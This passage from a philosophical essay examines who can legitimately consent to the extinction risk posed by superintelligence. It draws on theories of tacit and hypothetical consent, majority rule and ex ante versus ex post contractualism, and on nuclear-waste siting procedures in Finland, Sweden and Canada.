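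The Cambridge board spent about 100 hours on its subject and heard at least 35 witnesses. A repeat of the Harvard study on that scale would recruit members by lot to avoid relying on volunteers, as GM Nation's organisers also tried to do, and assign them at random to different opening speakers. If the groups still disagreed after hearing the other side's witnesses, the order of the briefing would have had too much influence for a decision about human extinction.

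## Who can consent on behalf of everyone affected?

In 1977 the Cambridge council accepted the remaining risk of recombinant DNA research on behalf of about 100,000 residents, most of whom had never attended a hearing. Public bodies have to make such decisions without everyone's consent, because requiring it would let any exposed person block almost anything. Philosophers have proposed three substitutes for individual consent: tacit consent, hypothetical consent, and authorisation by a majority or its representatives.

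### Tacit consent

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its laws. Similarly, a diner who orders a meal agrees to pay for it without saying so, and a club member who stays after the fees rise accepts them.

The diner and the club member know what their conduct means and could easily have acted otherwise. David Hume replied to Locke in 1748 that a poor peasant who cannot afford to emigrate has no such choice. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. People exposed to the risk from superintelligence are in a similar position, because they cannot leave the planet and giving up chatbots would not make them safer.

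Tacit consent works better for ordinary risks that users know about and can easily avoid, such as a chatbot's invented facts. If a government announced a plan for superintelligence, invited objections, and went ahead because few people objected, it would be treating silence as consent, even from the many people who had never heard of the plan.

### Hypothetical consent

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger because the stranger would almost certainly agree. A developer might use the same reasoning to argue that people would accept the risk from AI if they understood the benefits to them.

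The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. Nobody may force him to sell it at that price on Wednesday.

In *Hypothetical Consent*, Enoch (2017) defends a limited role for considering what people would agree to if asked. He separates two concerns about autonomy: sovereignty, which means having the final say over one's own life, and non-alienation, which means living in line with one's own values. If a patient whose religion forbids blood transfusions is unconscious, her doctors can respect her values by considering what she would have wanted. But if she is awake, they need to ask her rather than guess, because the decision is hers.

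Most people exposed to AI risk are able to answer for themselves, so hypothetical consent is a poor excuse for not asking them. It is also easy to manipulate, because the answer depends on the conditions someone imagines. In the SARA survey, half of the Australians refused longer lives at a 1% risk of catastrophe. An enthusiast could say they would have agreed if they had done the arithmetic, and a critic could say the others would have refused if they had really pictured the catastrophe. Hypothetical consent is more useful for people who cannot answer, such as infants, although somebody else still has to judge what they would want.

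### May a majority accept a risk of death for everyone?

If 60% of people want to go ahead and 40% refuse, stopping overrules more people than going ahead. This is a good argument for majority rule when one decision has to cover everyone. Democracies already use it for deadly risks. A parliament that raises a speed limit, for example, can expect more deaths, including some among people who opposed the change.

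When a parliament raises a speed limit, few people think this violates the rights of those who opposed it. The added risk to each opponent is small, they use the same roads as everyone else, and they can campaign for the next parliament to lower the limit.

A vote on superintelligence would meet one of these conditions, since the majority would face the same danger it imposed on others. In this respect it would be fairer than a vote on conscription, in which older voters can send younger men to war. But even if everyone faced the same danger, younger voters would have more to lose because they have more years left to live.

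The other conditions fail if the risk is large. A 10% chance of extinction means 100 expected deaths for every 1,000 people who refused, whether the vote was 51 to 49 or 90 to 10. A bigger majority overrules fewer people but doesn't make them any safer. The people who refused could not reverse the decision after a catastrophe. If the majority refused instead, it could change its mind the next year, though some people would have died in the meantime.

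A majority therefore has a good claim to accept a small, shared and reversible risk on behalf of people who refuse it, but a poor claim to accept a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Elected representatives have no better claim, because voters cannot give them authority the majority lacks.

### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, a version of hypothetical agreement in which every person counts separately. Under this theory, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and nobody may add up many small objections to outweigh one large one.

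In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television station is suffering severe electric shocks during a World Cup match. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for 15 minutes. They should do so no matter how many millions of viewers it annoys, because no single viewer's loss is comparable to his suffering.

Risk makes the theory harder to apply, because nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed. On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's objection depends on their prospects before the outcome is known, so a small chance of death gives everyone a small objection. On the ex post view, it depends on how people will fare in the end, including whoever turns out to be the victim.

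In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless officials produce a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would die.

Rüger (2018) illustrates the argument with numbers in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the riskier vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child. Each child's guardian, caring only about that child, would choose it. Officials who chose it could then tell each family that they had done what was best for its child. On the ex post view, however, officials should choose the safer vaccine, because a child who dies has a much stronger objection than one who loses the use of a leg.

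Rüger thinks contractualists should reject this argument, though he finds it seductive. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate boxes, 25 of them made of protective glass. The villain will either kill the one unprotected hostage or fire at the others, which would leave each of them permanently but slightly disfigured. If everyone can see that the unprotected hostage is Zeta, contractualists would save her.

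If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the fatal box, and on Rüger's numbers each has slightly better prospects if the villain kills whoever is in it (9.62, compared with 9.52). The ex ante view therefore permits the killing just because nobody knows who the victim is. This is a strong objection, since the victim dies whether or not anyone knows who it is.

Frick also accepts that his view goes too far in some cases. On his view, we should rescue one trapped miner rather than spend the same money to cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 others. If there were 1,000 others, the safety work would save about 20 lives, and he would let other moral principles override his theory. Rüger replies that defenders of the ex post view could do the same whenever their theory gave a bad answer.

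### Eight thousand deaths, or a tiny chance of eight billion

The two views also differ on extinction. Suppose a treatment would give each of 8 billion people an extra month of healthy life. One version is a vaccine that kills one recipient in a million, or about 8,000 people. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody and is otherwise harmless.

Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases. For someone with 40 years left, either version shortens expected life by about 21 minutes in exchange for the month. The table shows how the two cases would be judged under several theories, including the version of contractualism in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021).

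| Theory | Vaccine that kills about 8,000 | One-in-a-million chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up gains and losses for people now alive | Accept | Accept, with the same totals |
| Ex ante contractualism (Frick) | Accept, because everyone's prospects improve | Accept for the same reason |
| Ex ante contractualism using objective chances (Steuwer) | Refuse if genes already determine who will die, accept if chance does | Accept if the outcome is a matter of chance |
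| Ex post contractualism, with objections discounted by their odds | Refuse, because somebody is virtually certain to die | Accept, because even the worst-off person has only a tiny chance of dying |
| Ex post contractualism, without discounting | Refuse | Refuse |
| Adding up gains and losses for future people too | Accept | Harder to accept, because extinction also prevents all later lives |

Simple addition and Frick's view both treat the two alike, because simple addition depends only on the total and Frick's view depends only on each person's prospects, which are identical.

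The ex post view with discounting is meant to protect victims, yet it forbids the vaccine and permits the gamble with everyone's life. With the vaccine, about 8,000 people will lose decades so that others can have a month. In the gamble, everyone shares the same fate, so nobody has a stronger objection than anyone else, and each objection is only one-millionth as strong as an objection to certain death. Steuwer argues that contractualists could reach a stricter answer by adding up everyone's objections, but they would then struggle to explain why the viewers' annoyance cannot outweigh the worker's pain.

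Refusing to discount avoids that result but creates another serious problem, because almost everything people do carries some chance of killing someone. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried, 2015) argues that contractualist principles extended to such ordinary conduct would "rule out all action" unless they reintroduced aggregation under another name.

Steuwer's own view depends on whether a victim's fate is already settled. If a gene makes the vaccine deadly, its carriers face certain death, though nobody can name them, and their objection counts in full. If a random process picks the victims, nobody is doomed beforehand. This distinction is hard to apply to AI. A developer's training may already have determined whether a particular system would escape control, so the uncertainty could be ignorance rather than chance. In that case, either everyone is doomed or nobody is,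 and no smaller group has a special objection.

Tomi Francis objects to both camps, arguing that people should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few. This fits the widespread feeling that extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. Counting future people gives one reason for that feeling. If 100 more generations of 8 billion would follow, the one-in-a-million gamble would prevent 800,000 future lives on average, in addition to the 8,000 expected deaths. With the vaccine, nearly all of those future people would still be born.

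These theories disagree most about tiny risks, but an extra month of life could not justify a 10% chance of extinction under any theory in the table. That risk takes an expected four years from someone with 40 years left, so justifying it would require a very large benefit to each person, including the person with the least to gain.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation. If the vaccine was justifiable to everyone beforehand, it is unclear what the state owes the families of the 8,000. Most people would think it owes them something, which is a reason to consider outcomes as well as prospects.

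### Children, future people and foreigners

More than two billion people are under 18, and few of them can vote. Parents normally consent to a child's medical treatment, but doctors and courts can overrule them if their decision puts the child in serious danger. Parents cannot use this authority to accept a risk that is good for them but bad for the child.

Future people cannot even have guardians who know them. Contractualists use "standpoints" to represent people they cannot identify, such as the standpoint of someone living near a waste store in 2150. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues that a standpoint matters only if a real person occupies it. He compares firing a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at a person with destroying a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected deaths are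 equal, but he would rather destroy the box, because if it is empty, he owes nobody a justification.

On this reasoning, people living in 2150 can object to a world in which AI has taken away their freedom. If humanity is extinct by then, nobody will exist to object to never having been born. Contractualism can therefore justify protecting future people from a bad life, but someone who thinks their absence would itself be a great loss needs a different theory.

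Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's population. People elsewhere share the danger but cannot vote for the legislators who could limit it. The international legal duty that Druzin and colleagues describe might protect them, but it would not give them a say.

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which is why a town should not decide alone to dump sewage upstream of another. But the principle is hard to apply consistently, because who is affected depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who votes. Giving a vote to everyone whom any option could affect would let foreigners vote on American interest rates. This difficulty mostly disappears for extinction, because it would affect everyone alive, wherever they lived.

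The principle also doesn't specify how large a say each person should have. If votes were proportional to remaining years of life, a 20-year-old with 60 years left would have seven and a half times as many as an 80-year-old with 8. The older voter could object that she needs new medicine sooner. Equal votes are simpler, and hardly anybody would trust a government to calculate weighted ones. Under either system, having a say is weaker than consenting, because people on the losing side have had a say in a decision they didn't consent to.

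Governments could vote on their citizens' behalf, but some represent them badly. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr's observation that autocracies and military organisations set risk limits more to preserve the regime than to protect individuals. A global citizens' assembly could include people from such countries, but it would leave out children and future generations.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes a mixed procedure that might help, although it is about which values AI should follow rather than how much risk to accept. Organisers first ask people which reasons matter, and experts then add important reasons that people missed. Trustees for children and future people could also add missing reasons before a vote on AI risk. They could not consent for the people they represented, but they could make voters consider those people.

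### Asking communities to store nuclear waste

Finland, Sweden and Canada have spent decades seeking local consent to bury spent nuclear fuel deep underground. The fuel stays hazardous for many thousands of years. In the 1980s and 1990s, authorities in several countries chose sites first and defended them afterwards, but local opposition defeated many of these plans. *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen, 2021) describes how officials turned to voluntary participation, local vetoes and benefits for the host communities.

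Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 requires the local council's approval before a nuclear waste repository can go ahead. The power company TVO first identified 102 possible areas, including Eurajoki, where it already had the Olkiluoto nuclear plant. In 1993 Eurajoki's council voted to keep a statement forbidding a repository. It removed the statement the next year, after Parliament banned the export and import of nuclear waste.

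Negotiations over compensation followed. The waste company Posiva leased a mansion from the municipality and lent it €6.9 million for a new home for the elderly. The municipality repaid the loan from the rent. In January 2000, the council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7. Parliament ratified the government's decision in 2001 by 159 votes to 3, according to Posiva's *Selecting the Site*.

*Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (Kojo, 2008) gives reasons to doubt how free this choice was. TVO's taxes made up a third of Eurajoki's tax revenue in the late 1980s. Some councillors feared that a neighbouring municipality, a few hundred metres from the plant, would get the repository and the tax from it, leaving Eurajoki almost as close to the waste but with less money. Researchers obtained the minutes of the compensation talks only in 2006, after a court ruling.

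In Sweden, protests stopped the waste company SKB from drilling test holes in 1985. In 1992, SKB wrote to every municipality asking for volunteers. Two northern municipalities that agreed to early studies, Storuman and Malå, later voted against further work in referendums, and SKB left. It then turned to places that already had nuclear facilities and chose Östhammar in 2009. Östhammar's council gave its approval in October 2020.

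Unlike Finnish municipalities, Swedish ones received money from the national waste fund to inform themselves and their residents. Kari and colleagues found that Östhammar challenged the company and the authorities, whereas Eurajoki mostly trusted the safety regulator and focused on the local economy. But Kojo notes doubts about whether a Swedish veto would survive a conflict with the central government, while Finnish law left no such uncertainty.

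In 2010, Canada began looking for communities willing to host a nuclear waste repository, and 22 had expressed interest by 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Canadian town declares willingness to host repository*. By the end of 2019, two candidate sites remained. TimminsToday's *Northern First Nation votes yes to nuclear waste site* reports that the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) required approval from both the municipality and the local First Nation.

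In Ignace, residents as young as 16 could vote, and a volunteer committee advised the council, according to NWMO's *Township of Ignace confirms it is a willing host community*. A hosting agreement promised the town benefits throughout the project, so it would no longer have to negotiate funding every year. South Bruce, the other candidate municipality, voted yes with 51.2% in favour, a margin of 78 votes. The result would have reversed if 40 yes voters had voted no.

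Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, the First Nation near Ignace, also voted yes in November 2024, but Exchange Monitor's *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation consents to storage of spent fuel in Canada* reports that its announcement did not give the tally. Sarnia News Today's *Wabigoon Lake backs nuclear waste project shifting focus to Saugeen Ojibway Nation* (2024) reports that the First Nation stressed that its vote "does not signify approval of the project", only willingness to enter the next phase of study. The First Nation near South Bruce would not hold a vote until its members had seen a hosting agreement. NWMO chose the site near Ignace later that month.

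Even here, people can dispute whose consent was needed. The site is about 43 km from Ignace and 21 km from Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. WTNFN, an alliance that opposes the project, points out that the site is in the heart of Treaty 3 territory, which also includes many other First Nations. People along the transport routes had no veto either.

In October 2026, Finland's government granted the world's first operating licence for a repository for spent nuclear fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The regulator took about four years to review the application and must still inspect the facility before it opens. Sweden began building its repository in 2025, according to enikos.gr's *Στη Φινλανδία η πρώτη μόνιμη «αποθήκη» πυρηνικών αποβλήτων στον κόσμο*. Canada has a site but no repository yet.

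### What could carry over to a risk without a boundary

A local veto works because the waste company can go somewhere else. When Storuman and Malå refused, SKB found another host, and the two municipalities avoided the risk of a repository. If one country refused superintelligence and another built it, the first would still be in danger. A veto for every country would solve that problem, but any one of nearly 200 governments could then block the project permanently or sell its approval to the highest bidder.

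A version of Canada's double approval would be more practical. A treaty could permit superintelligence only if countries with frontier developers and countries without them each approved it as a group. Neither group could accept the risk on the other's behalf. Each would still have to overrule its own dissenters, as South Bruce did by 78 votes.

Wabigoon Lake's conditional yes is another useful model. Countries could approve AI research, training and release separately, with a real chance to refuse at each stage. The Finnish and Canadian hosts gave their approval years before any waste was due to arrive, and people asked about AI would need to give theirs before any system was capable of escaping.

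Sweden's funding for municipalities would also be a good model for AI. Countries without frontier developers have few people who can check a company's safety claims, and a levy on developers could pay for independent experts whom those countries choose themselves. Finland's separate safety review matters just as much, because Posiva still had to convince the regulator even with Eurajoki's approval.

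Payments are harder to copy. A guaranteed share of the benefits could give people in poorer countries a reason to agree, and would meet part of Hansson's demand for fairness. But a government that badly needed the money might accept a danger its citizens would refuse.

The need for the project also differs. Spent fuel already exists, so if a town refuses it, the waste stays in storage somewhere else. Nobody has built superintelligence, and refusing it would leave no dangerous object to deal with, so its supporters would have to show that people need it at all.
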